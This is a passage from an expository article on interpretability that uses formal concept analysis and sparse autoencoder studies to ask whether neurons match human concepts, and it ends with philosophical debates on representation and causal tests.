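| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | No |
| Bat | Yes | No | No |
| Snake | No | No | No |

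The eagle and the sparrow form a concept because they are the only animals that both fly and have feathers. The eagle and the bat do not, because flying is the only attribute they share and the sparrow flies too. Any two concepts have a meet, the largest concept contained in both, and a join, the smallest concept that contains both. The meet of "flies" and "has feathers" consists of the eagle and the sparrow. The join is defined by the attributes that all members of both concepts share. Here there are none, so the join contains every animal in the table, including the snake, and is broader than "flies OR has feathers".

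If a single point lies on every attribute's boundary, moving the origin there makes every threshold zero. Each concept's region is then a cone, which contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The cone is also the set of all nonnegative combinations of a finite list of directions. A common boundary point always exists when the attribute directions are linearly independent, which is possible for at most d attributes. Superposition implies more attributes than dimensions, in which case a common point usually does not exist.

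Xiong proves that thresholded directions produce a lattice, but any table of yes and no entries produces one, even if the directions and thresholds are random. The substantive question is whether a model's directions reproduce human attributes and the hierarchy among human concepts. Xiong reports that they do for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, with the hierarchy taken from WordNet. WordNet does not list attributes, so GPT-4o chose them and decided which objects have which. The test of the attribute directions therefore measures agreement with another language model, and it measures agreement with people only to the extent that GPT-4o's answers match theirs.

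## From a neuron back to a concept

With Xiong's lattice, one starts from human attributes and looks for directions that match them. Interpretability researchers often do the reverse, starting from a neuron and looking for a concept. The two searches can give different answers, even with the same data and score.

In the tiger example from Zhang and colleagues, neurons 1, 2 and 4 cover tigers, and neuron 4 also covers cars. The table extends the example to five photographs.

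| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger A | Fires | Fires | – | Fires |
| Tiger B | Fires | Fires | – | Fires |
| Lion | Fires | – | – | – |
| Zebra | – | Fires | – | – |
| Car | – | – | Fires | Fires |

Neurons 1, 2 and 4 tie as the best match for "tiger". Each fires on both tiger photographs and one other, for an F1 of 0.8. If a researcher starts from a neuron instead, the best concept for neuron 1 is "big cat", with an F1 of 1, and for neuron 2 it is "striped animal". Only neuron 4, which has the least coherent activation set, leads back to "tiger", because no ordinary word covers tigers and cars but leaves out lions and zebras.

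Zhang and colleagues measured how often the searches disagree on their artificial clusters. For each cluster, they found the unit with the highest F1, then checked which cluster had the highest F1 with that unit. If it was a different cluster, a researcher who started from the unit would give it the wrong name. The first version of their paper reports these shares of wrongly named units when the task is separation:

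| Clusters | SAE | 4 neurons | 16 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not overlapping | ReLU | 44% | 17% | 1% |
| Not overlapping | Top-K | 70% | 14% | 1% |
| Overlapping | ReLU | 69% | 45% | 22% |
| Overlapping | Top-K | 82% | 41% | 31% |

Almost all the disagreements came from poor matches. Across all conditions, the searches disagreed 81% of the time when the unit's F1 was between 0.2 and 0.4, but only 4% of the time between 0.6 and 0.8, and practically never above that. Human concepts could produce more disagreement, because the reverse search chose from only 8 or 12 names, and neither list contained a broader category like "big cat".

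### Formal concept analysis

Each search keeps only the best match, while formal concept analysis, the mathematics behind Xiong's lattice, keeps all of them. In 2008, Endres and Földiák applied it to recordings from biological neurons, and Hirth and Hanika later applied it to artificial networks.

The method starts from a table like the one above and defines two maps. The map f takes a set of inputs C to all the neurons that fire on every input in C. The map g takes a set of neurons M to all the inputs on which every neuron in M fires. Writing θ_N for the activation set of neuron N,

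f(C) = {N : C ⊆ θ_N},

g(M) = {x : x ∈ θ_N for every N in M}.

g(M) is the activation set of the unit M. If M is empty, g(M) is the whole data domain. In the example, f takes the two tigers to neurons 1, 2 and 4, and g takes those three neurons back to the two tigers. But only neuron 1 fires on the lion, and g takes neuron 1 to the lion and both tigers.

The two maps form a Galois connection, which means that for any C and M,

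M ⊆ f(C) if and only if C ⊆ g(M).

The proof is one sentence long: each side is true exactly when every neuron in M fires on every input in C.

Setting M = f(C) makes the left side true, so C ⊆ g(f(C)). Going from inputs to neurons and back therefore never loses an input, though it may add some. Repeating the process adds no more inputs. Let D = g(f(C)). Since D contains C, a neuron that fires on all of D also fires on all of C, so f(D) ⊆ f(C). By the definition of g, every neuron in f(C) fires on all of D, so f(C) ⊆ f(D). Hence f(D) = f(C), and g(f(D)) = g(f(C)) = D.

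D is the closure of C, and C is closed if it equals its closure. This gives an exact criterion for a trained network. Provided that at least one neuron covers C, some unit separates C if and only if

g(f(C)) = C.

The inputs on which all the covering neurons fire must be exactly those in C. If the equation holds, f(C) is a unit that separates C. Conversely, if some unit M separates C, then g(M) = C, and every neuron in M belongs to f(C). Adding neurons can only shrink the activation set, so g(f(C)) ⊆ g(M) = C. Since C ⊆ g(f(C)) always holds, g(f(C)) = C.

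The criterion tests for exact separation by checking only the unit that combines all the covering neurons, rather than searching through every combination. This unit's activation set lies inside that of every other unit that covers C, so no unit with full recall has higher precision. Closure depends only on the neurons the network has, whereas the convex hull conditions determine whether suitable neurons could exist.

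The five photographs have 32 subsets, of which seven are closed:

| Closed set | Neurons that fire on all of it |
|---|---|
| All five photographs | None |
| Tigers and lion | 1 |
| Tigers and zebra | 2 |
| Tigers and car | 4 |
| Tigers | 1, 2, 4 |
| Car | 3, 4 |
| No photographs | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

These sets form a lattice when ordered by inclusion. If one set contains another, the smaller set has more neurons in common. The join of two closed sets is the closure of their union. The join of "tigers" and "car" is just their union, because neuron 4 fires on exactly those photographs. The join of "tigers and lion" with "tigers and zebra" is all five photographs, because no neuron fires on all four animals.

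The lattice does not contain "lion". No unit in this network fires on the lion alone, although a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 might reasonably have named that neuron after lions.

### Polysemanticity, splitting and absorption

A neuron is polysemantic if it belongs to both f(C₁) and f(C₂) for two concepts that people regard as unrelated. Neuron 4 is polysemantic because it fires on both tigers and cars. It can still belong to a precise unit, since neurons 1 and 4 fire together only on tigers.

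Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE has several narrow neurons in place of a smaller SAE's broad one. In terms of sets,

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ,

with little overlap between the parts. For example, a "dog" neuron might give way to neurons for poodles, terriers and so on. If no neuron in the larger SAE covers all dogs, f(dog) is empty and the closure of "dog" is the whole data domain. The concept has dropped out of the lattice even though the narrow neurons jointly cover it, because a unit combines neurons only by AND.

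Feature absorption, introduced earlier with mathematics and algebra, concerns a concept C₁ inside a broader concept C₂. It occurs when the neuron that researchers have named after C₂ fails to fire on part of C₁:

μ(C₁ \ θ_C₂) > 0.

Training can favour this outcome. If the algebra neuron's decoder direction includes what all mathematical text has in common, the SAE can reconstruct an algebra token's activation with one active neuron instead of two. This lowers the sparsity penalty in a ReLU SAE and frees one of the K places in a Top-K SAE.

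In the exact lattice, absorption cannot happen. A neuron that covers mathematics also covers algebra, because every input about algebra is also about mathematics. If a supposed mathematics neuron misses some algebra, it doesn't cover mathematics and has been mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing each neuron named after a broad concept by checking whether it fires on the narrower concepts inside it.

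### A word for tigers and cars

Neuron 4 counts as polysemantic partly because English has no word for "tiger or car". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that because people and machines have different concepts, understanding AI requires new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. As a proof of concept, they introduce one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied. These words help steer a model, but they do not show that a neuron that looks polysemantic represents a coherent machine concept.

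If researchers could coin a word for any activation set, no neuron would ever be polysemantic, just as a formula of unlimited length can describe any neuron. But Hewitt and colleagues require a good new word to be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information. "Tiger or car" would probably fail the first requirement.

The superposition account instead attributes the mixture to a network storing more concepts than it has dimensions. Some neurons must then respond to several concepts, regardless of which concepts people have words for. One piece of evidence is that SAEs can separate the responses of such neurons without human labels. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), SAEs trained on the early layers of an image classifier split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were each closer to having a single meaning. The SAE features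 also included curve detectors that filled gaps in the set already known from individual neurons.

Such a split suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original neuron mixed unrelated things, because larger SAEs also split concepts that people regard as single, such as "dog". Toy models avoid this problem because their designers know which features the inputs contain. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) changed which local minimum training reached, which made such models less polysemantic without increasing the training loss. The mixing in these models was therefore real, but a good part of it was avoidable. The less polysemantic solutions had moderately negative biases, and lowering a ReLU neuron's bias shrinks its activation set.

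A neuron can also be polysemantic when its layer has at least as many dimensions as concepts. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two concepts, one in the direction (1, 1) and the other in the direction (1, −1). A neuron that reads only the first coordinate fires for both. Neurons aligned with the two concept directions would each fire for only one, so the polysemanticity here comes from how the neurons are aligned.

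Neuron 4 fires on tigers and cars, and the dispute is about what makes the two "unrelated". The standard could come from human vocabulary or from the rest of the network. In the example, neuron 1 fires on tigers but not on the car, and neuron 3 fires on the car but not on tigers, so the layer distinguishes the two without relying on human vocabulary. If every neuron fired on both or on neither, there would be no reason in the table to count them as two concepts.

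### Twenty-six letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues tried formal concept analysis on a real language model, using a spelling task. They took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and treated each of the 26 first letters as a concept, so the concept "s" is the set of tokens that start with s. They placed each token after two lines of examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded its activation vector at layer 12. A linear probe trained on these vectors identified the first letter with an accuracy of 0.958, so the vectors contained the first-letter information that an SAE would need to extract.

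The researchers tested 36 SAEs, half of them ReLU and half Top-K. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 neurons, with six levels of sparsity for each width. They chose neurons using 80% of the tokens and scored them on the other 20%.

Exact closure is of little use on data like this, because a neuron that misses one token out of thousands no longer covers the letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a neuron as covering a letter if it fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. But the intersection of all the covering neurons can then exclude most of those tokens. If five neurons each fire on 70% of the tokens and miss independently, all five fire together on only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In the study, the intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens for 84% of letters in Top-K SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs. The researchers instead represented each letter by its smallest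 cover, the covering neuron that fires on the fewest tokens. If that neuron fired on more than half of the vocabulary, they counted the letter as having no neuron.

The smallest cover counted as roughly matching its letter if its recall and precision were both at least 0.7. Of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter, 5% passed (9% for Top-K and 2% for ReLU). In another 55%, the neuron covered its letter and no other, with a median recall of 0.97, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, which implies a precision of about 0.36. In the remaining 40%, the neuron also covered another letter or the letter had no neuron.

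The 70% rule favours broad neurons. A neuron with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.36 counts as a cover even though its F1 is only 0.48, while one with a recall of 0.69 and perfect precision does not, even though its F1 is 0.82. To check whether this explained the result, Zhang and colleagues chose the neuron with the highest F1 instead. They got the same neuron in 63% of cases, and still only 5% matched. Where the two choices differed, the neuron with the highest F1 covered only a small part of the letter or had nothing to do with it. Choosing the smallest cover therefore does not explain the low rate of matches, though a looser standard for a match would raise it.

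Most of the false alarms followed a pattern. The neurons fired on 25% to 90% of the tokens that had the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of the tokens that had it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a neuron represents roughly "the letter near the start". That description is incomplete, because their own examples for b include "getBean" and "listBox", where b begins the second word. They also compared the neurons with this description, three other simple ones and a rule written by the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and every description had an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65 over the whole vocabulary.

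The choice of test tokens could hide this poor fit. On a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, the language model's rules scored 0.73, and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. Such a sample has too few ordinary non-instances to noticeably lower the score of a description that is too broad.

### Nested concepts

One human concept often contains another. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so one might expect the tokens that activate the neuron for "st" to also activate the neuron for "s". Zhang and colleagues tested 1,614 nested pairs in each of the 36 SAEs, or 58,104 cases. They counted one neuron as inside another if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it also activated the other. The table gives the results as percentages, with random subsets of the larger concept as controls.

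| Nested pair | Still nested | Same neuron for both | Not nested | No neuron for the larger concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Two-letter prefix in a letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Random subset of a letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list in a group, such as weekdays in time | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Random subset of a group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

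(In the few remaining cases, the neuron for the larger concept was inside the neuron for the smaller one.)

The 0.8% figure makes the result look worse than it is. About two-thirds of the pairs put a three-letter prefix inside a two-letter one, such as "str" inside "st", and there is no obvious reason for an SAE to have a separate neuron for each. When both concepts in a pair share a neuron, the SAE does not distinguish them, but it does not contradict their order either. When the larger concept had a neuron, that neuron also covered the smaller concept in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair.

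The pairs that are not nested are more informative, because random subsets rarely produce them. In one Top-K SAE, the smallest cover for "tw" was the neuron for w, which fires on 5,138 tokens. Only 6% of those tokens also activate the neuron for t. If letter neurons respond to a letter anywhere near the start, "tw" has both t and w as parents in the SAE, whereas the human hierarchy is a tree that gives it only one. The rule then selects whichever neuron fires on fewer tokens.

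Allowing 30% exceptions also weakens nesting. Exact inclusion is transitive, so if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Under the 70% rule, A can count as inside B and B as inside C even when A and C share no tokens. Suppose A has 10 tokens, all among B's 100, and C contains 70 of B's tokens. All 10 of A's tokens could be among the 30 that C lacks. But exact inclusion would have left almost nothing to measure, because the larger concept had no neuron in 96% of nested pairs.

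It is unclear how far a spelling task generalises. The study used isolated tokens at one layer of one model, so it could not detect neurons that depend on the meaning of a longer passage. First letters are also odd concepts, because words that share one usually have nothing else in common. The word lists are closer to ordinary concepts and were nested more often, but they also broke the human hierarchy more often. On other data, single neurons were no better at separating concepts. The smallest cover contained no other concept for about 60% of letters, compared with 22% to 26% of Imagenette classes and 10% to 16% of Yelp concepts. The SAEs differed in size and training, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that letters were an especially hard case.

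### Absorption as overlap

Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the same first-letter task. Under their criterion, as Zhang and colleagues apply it, a token is absorbed if the probe identifies its first letter correctly, none of the letter's main neurons fires, and some other active neuron supplies the letter's direction through its decoder. In the widest Top-K SAEs, 22% to 32% of tokens were absorbed when 20 to 40 neurons were active per token. The share was at most 2.4% in any Top-K SAE with 160 or more active neurons per token, and at most 7.8% in ReLU SAEs.

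The usual explanation is that a narrower "child" feature has absorbed its parent. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 7,067 absorbing neurons they examined had an activation set contained in that of the letter's neuron. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

In their clearest case, neuron 3477 of a Top-K SAE represents the concept "starts with s", with a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. It misses 682 test tokens that start with s. Of these, 486 count as absorbed, 306 of them by neuron 2108. That neuron fires on "stal" and "stasis", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with s. It seems to represent "st" anywhere in a token. When a token starts with "st", both concepts apply, but only the more specific neuron fires.

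The lack of nesting is weaker evidence against the usual explanation than it seems, because that explanation also predicts it. If a narrow neuron fires in place of a broad one, its activation set will lie largely outside the broad neuron's. However, a true child of "s" would fire only on tokens that start with s. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing neurons' tokens did not start with the relevant letter, which does count against the explanation.

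Absorption also depended heavily on sparsity. The table compares three Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 neurons each. A neuron counts as a child if at least half of its tokens start with the letter.

| Active neurons per token | Letter's tokens on which only a child fires | Chance that the parent fires when a child does | Letters for which the parent fires on at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
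| 40 | 35% | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.99 | 8.9 |

The sparsest SAE shows absorption, the middle one has something close to a proper hierarchy, and in the densest, each letter's main neuron is badly polysemantic. Any claim about whether SAEs are hierarchical therefore needs to specify their sparsity.

Splitting was messier than its definition suggests. Zhang and colleagues searched the sparsest of these SAEs for the pieces of a letter's neuron from a smaller SAE. They found a median of 579 pieces, which together covered 75% of the original neuron's activation set. The smallest neuron that contained nearly all of the pieces had an activation set 11 times as large as the union of the pieces.

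Of the tokens missed by a letter's smallest cover, only 19% met the criterion for absorption. Many of the others were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", whose first letter the language model itself encodes only weakly.

### Concepts without a human name

Zhang and colleagues started from the neurons, pooling the 269,580 that fired on at least 30 tokens but not on most of the vocabulary. Of these, 89% matched no letter, prefix, capitalisation or leading space. Claude Haiku 5.5 could write a rule for 79% of a random sample, but only 26% of the neurons had a rule that was good at predicting which new tokens would activate them.

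The neurons did have a hierarchy of their own. Some neurons fired only on tokens where a broader neuron also fired. When the broader neuron fired on less than 1% of tokens, the narrower neuron's concept was a kind of the broader neuron's concept in 70% of the 40 pairs tested. For example, the neurons for Reuters and CNN both fired only where one for news media did. But 87% of the broader neurons fired on more than 10% of tokens, and for those the relation held in only 3% of the pairs tested. Starting from a neuron is also easier than starting from a human concept, because a language model can try to describe any set of tokens, whereas a search for a given concept is limited to the neurons in the SAE.

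Some concepts appeared only where two neurons fired together. The researchers examined 120 pairs of neurons that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 of them, a rule described the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, one neuron responded to names from the ancient world, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and the other to words for old things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Both fired on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". In seven of the 37 pairs, a language model found nothing in common between the two neurons, but the tokens they shared had a clear theme. A neuron for forms of "add" and one for verbs of arranging and sorting overlapped on verbs for adding, inserting, attaching and removing.

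The model's judgements about these pairs deserve little weight because they did not predict how well a rule would fit new tokens. It judged that the intersection captured what the two neurons share for 38% of the well-described pairs and 37% of the rest.

A good description did not reliably lead back to the neurons it came from. For each of the 37 pairs of neurons, Zhang and colleagues took all the tokens that fitted the rule and looked for the smallest neuron that covered them. In 24 cases, they found a third, much larger neuron. One pair's intersection consisted of farming terms, but the search from "farming terms" led to a neuron for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

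## Whether a matching set is enough for representation

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that fires on every dog in a large collection and on nothing else. To conclude that it represents dogs, one could argue as follows:

1. A concept is the set of its instances.
2. What a neuron represents, its content, is its activation set.
3. So a neuron whose activation set equals the concept set represents the concept.

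Philosophers have challenged both premises. Experiments raise a separate objection to the conclusion, because a neuron can match a concept without affecting anything the network does.

### Different concepts with the same instances

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a standard counterexample to the first premise in 1951. Assume that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and every creature with kidneys has a heart. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" then have the same instances, but they are different concepts, since one concerns pumping blood and the other filtering it. In a collection of animal photographs, their concept sets are equal, so a neuron has the same recall, precision and IoU for both, no matter how many photographs of real animals the collection includes.

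Concepts without instances cause a similar problem. No photograph of a real animal shows a unicorn or a dragon, so both concept sets are empty. Every neuron detects both concepts, because neither has an instance it could miss, and a neuron that never fires separates both.

One reply is to widen the data domain to include inputs about things that don't exist. A language model can process a sentence about an invented animal with a heart and no kidneys, and an image model can process a drawing of a unicorn. If a neuron fires on the sentence about the heart-only animal but not on one about a kidneys-only animal, it matches the concept "has a heart" better than "has kidneys". The philosopher David Lewis similarly identified a property with the set of all its instances, both actual and merely possible.

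Widening the domain does not settle every case. Every possible polygon with three sides also has three angles, so the two concepts cover the same shapes in any domain. A language model could have separate neurons for "three sides" and "three angles", but their activation sets would differ in the wordings they contain, not the shapes described. The result also depends on which invented inputs the researcher includes, just as approximation depends on the choice of ν.

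The strength of the heart example as an objection depends on what a property is. Class nominalists hold that a property is just the class of things that have it. For them, the first premise is close to a definition, and having a heart is the same property as having kidneys unless the class includes possible animals as well as actual ones. Platonists hold that properties exist independently of their instances, so two different properties can have all the same instances. On that view, a match between sets is evidence about which property a neuron tracks, but it isn't enough to identify the property.

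In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) raises a more practical version of the problem. Researchers have only a sample of a concept's instances, and a sample fits many concepts. The part of an image that shows an airplane also shows a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and a neuron could match either description.

Räz distinguishes a concept's instances from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. There is some evidence that networks learn such relations. A network trained to recognise scenes developed an airplane detector, which is useful for recognising both airfields and hangars. A heart neuron and a kidney neuron have the same activation set, but such relations might distinguish them if only the heart neuron's connections affected later neurons related to blood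 pressure.

Räz suggests reducing the uncertainty by combining methods that have different weaknesses. Concept activation vectors depend on a person's choice of examples, while feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron, depends on an optimisation procedure. Räz also proposes synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts such as body parts and textures. These could include shiny tubes that are not airplanes. Agreement between methods is still only as reliable as the methods themselves, and a person has to interpret the results of both.

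*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a parallel distinction for explanations of whole networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match too. For example, two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, and comparing their inputs and outputs would not distinguish them.

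Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, required more of concepts than a set of instances. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, work from five conditions that he set out in 1998:

- Concepts are particular mental items that act as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are parts of thoughts and of one another, and a whole inherits its content from its parts.
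- People learn quite a lot of them.
- Different people can have the very same concept.

A match between sets is directly relevant to the second condition. It also partly addresses the third, because a unit takes the intersection of its neurons' activation sets, just as "grey car" applies to whatever is both grey and a car. But intersection cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because they have the same parts in a different order. The first condition, about causes and effects, requires a different kind of test.

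### What counts as a misfire

Under the second premise, a neuron represents whatever makes it fire, so no neuron could ever misfire. Suppose a neuron fires on dogs and also on foxes at dusk. The premise implies that it represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is correct to fire on the fox, though it seems more natural to say that it represents dogs and sometimes misfires. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Fodor did much to make it prominent in the 1980s.

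Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "to be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." This requirement matters because people often explain a network's errors as misfires. They might say that a network called a fox a dog because its dog neuron fired when it shouldn't have. That explanation fails if the neuron's content included foxes all along, because then firing for a fox was not an error.

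The set criteria count the fox as a false alarm only because the researcher has already chosen "dog" as the concept to compare with the neuron. The criteria give no reason for that choice. Requiring separation for representation would also make mistakes within the data impossible, because a neuron that fired on even one fox in a finite collection would no longer represent dogs.

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a learning period fixes what a response represents, so later responses can be errors. For a network, this could mean requiring a match on the training data only. Fodor objected that a fox at dusk would have triggered the same response as a dog if one had appeared during the learning period, so it is unclear why the content should exclude foxes. He proposed instead that a neuron represents dogs, not foxes, if losing its response to dogs would also end its response to foxes, but not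 the reverse. This is hard to test in a network, because there are many ways to change the weights so that a neuron stops responding to dogs, and they may have different effects on its response to foxes.

Another reply appeals to function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on a theory in which systems get their functions from learning or selection. A trained network has a task, with a measure of how good each output is. If firing on foxes makes the outputs worse, it is an error by that measure.

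This works only if the training data distinguish the candidate concepts. If no fox at dusk appeared in training, "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk" applied to the same training examples, and training could not favour one over the other. The task may also be unclear. Harding notes that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives and can also learn a task from examples in a prompt. An SAE neuron is trained for yet another objective, helping to rebuild activation vectors with few active neurons. By that standard, firing on a fox is not an error if it makes the rebuilt vector more accurate.

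A third reply, based on graded scores, is that a neuron represents the concept it matches best and misfires wherever the match fails. Suppose the neuron fires on all 190 dogs in a collection and on 10 foxes at dusk. Its F1 is 0.97 for "dog" but 1 for "dog or fox at dusk", so the disjunction is the better match by score alone. Subtracting 0.05 for each additional concept reverses the order, because the disjunction drops to 0.95. The same penalty still sensibly leaves "tiger or car" as the best match for a neuron that fires on 100 tigers and 100 cars, because "tiger" alone scores only 0.67.

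But the result now depends on how many foxes the collection contains. With 190 foxes at dusk instead of 10, the F1 for "dog" falls to 0.67 and the disjunction wins, although the neuron has not changed. The researcher also chooses the size of the penalty and which concepts count as single, and the second choice raises the earlier problem of concepts without a human name.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

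Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun. Harding intends them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe and check it on new inputs |
| Use | The network uses that information for its task | Remove the information and see whether the output gets worse |
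| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about an input | Correct the information and see whether the output improves |

The first criterion is the closest to a match between sets. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone sees the activations h, and H(Z|h) the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss L cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so

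I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

A probe with a low loss therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information. In the collection of 100 photographs, 20 show dogs, so H(Z) is 0.72 bits. Neuron A fires on 40 of them, including all the dogs. Half the photographs it fires on show dogs, which leaves one bit of uncertainty when it fires and none when it does not. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits, so knowing whether neuron A fires gives 0.32 of the 0.72 bits.

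A neuron that fires on all dogs and nothing else provides all 0.72 bits of information about whether an input is a dog. A neuron that fires on everything except dogs provides the same information, even though its F1 for "dog" is zero. Full information is therefore necessary for a perfect match but not sufficient.

To test whether a network uses its information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions. The second condition prevents a false positive. For example, a language model might have to choose the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us" after a researcher tries to remove information about whether the nouns are singular or plural. If the change also scrambles the model's information about the sentence's grammatical structure, a wrong verb is not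 evidence that the model was using the singular–plural information.

Harding illustrates the third criterion with a hypothetical error in which BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift the activations until probes predicted "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should then judge the sentence more likely to be grammatical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the reverse test. A researcher inserts information from an input that has the property into one that lacks it, then checks whether the network is more likely to wrongly treat the second input as having the property.

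Under these tests, the neuron's firing on the fox counts as an error if removing the false "dog" information improves the network's output for that photograph. If the network only has to tell animals from vehicles, removing that information might make no difference, and the firing would not count as an error.

In principle, Harding's conditions must hold for every successful probe that plausibly reads the activations the way the later layers do. If those layers are linear, for example, the probes should be linear too. Nobody can train every such probe, so Harding recommends training several and treats representation as a matter of degree. Which probes are plausible remains an open problem.

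### Matching without use, and use without matching

Two neurons can have the same activation set but different effects. Suppose neurons x₁ and x₂ both output 1 on every dog and 0 on everything else, so each matches "dog" perfectly. The table shows whether the network can still recognise dogs after a researcher sets one or both neurons to zero.

| The network answers "dog" when | Without x₁ | Without x₂ | Without both |
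|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | No | No | No |

In the first network, x₂ matches the concept but has no effect. The second network depends on the pair of neurons, but removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is enough. Removing neurons one at a time can make it look as if the network uses neither.

Freiesleben cites a 2018 follow-up to network dissection in which removing a single unit from an image classifier had little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in the most extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane filters would probably do only minor damage, but small individual effects do not imply a small joint effect. In a 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau, Zhu and colleagues also removed filters in groups. When they removed the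 20 of 512 filters that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, accuracy on ski resorts fell nearly to chance, while accuracy on scenes in general fell far less.

In language models, the study that tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations on GPT-2 XL also intervened on neurons. The interventions gave little or no causal support even to the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. But those explanations also had many misses and false alarms, so the result doesn't clearly show that a neuron can match a concept without the model using it to represent that concept.

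Lovering and Pavlick ran a more controlled test of whether models use the information in their activations. They generated images in 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of five image models, three of them pretrained, identified the classes with about 98% accuracy. Separate linear probes for single features, such as a vertical layout, also worked on combinations absent from their training data. Their accuracy was about 75% when each layout, shape or outline appeared in only one training class, and higher when the training data was more varied.

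Lovering and Pavlick next removed the direction that best distinguished the layouts. The layout probe's accuracy mostly fell to chance, while the probes for shape and outline remained largely accurate. The classifier's own accuracy on layout stayed far above chance, though it should have fallen too if the class predictions had relied on the same direction. All five models failed this test, which was designed to reflect Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes.

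The removal method may explain this result, because it took out only the most prominent direction and the classifier could have relied on others. Removing more directions damaged all the features, including those the researchers wanted to preserve. The researchers also trained the classifier themselves, so the result shows that two linear classifiers can detect the same concept from different directions. It is weaker evidence about how an image model's own layers use the concept.

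In a more recent example, the 2026 weekday study by Gupta and colleagues found that a weekday's position on the ring held a little information about clock time but barely affected the hour the model predicted.

Networks can also use a concept that no neuron matches. In the rotation experiment, AlexNet's accuracy barely depended on how well its neurons matched human concepts. Freiesleben cites further experiments in which researchers used a term in the training loss to control how selectively neurons responded to classes. Discouraging selectivity sometimes improved accuracy, and encouraging it reduced accuracy. A network can evidently classify well without a dedicated neuron for each class.

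In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to take four vectors and decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. One natural method is to work out each equality separately and then compare the answers. The researchers looked for these intermediate answers by changing parts of the network's activations. Changing selected neurons generally worked worst. Changing linear combinations of neurons worked better, although much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. This suggests that the intermediate answers affected the output without having neurons of their own.

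### Causal tests with arbitrary maps

The experiment by Sutter and colleagues tests for causal abstraction, a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm in which interventions on one have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the other. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and record their activation vectors at some layer.
2. Apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites each vector in new coordinates.
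3. Copy the coordinates that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables from the second input to the first.
4. Reverse the map and run the remaining layers.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if its variable had changed in the same way.

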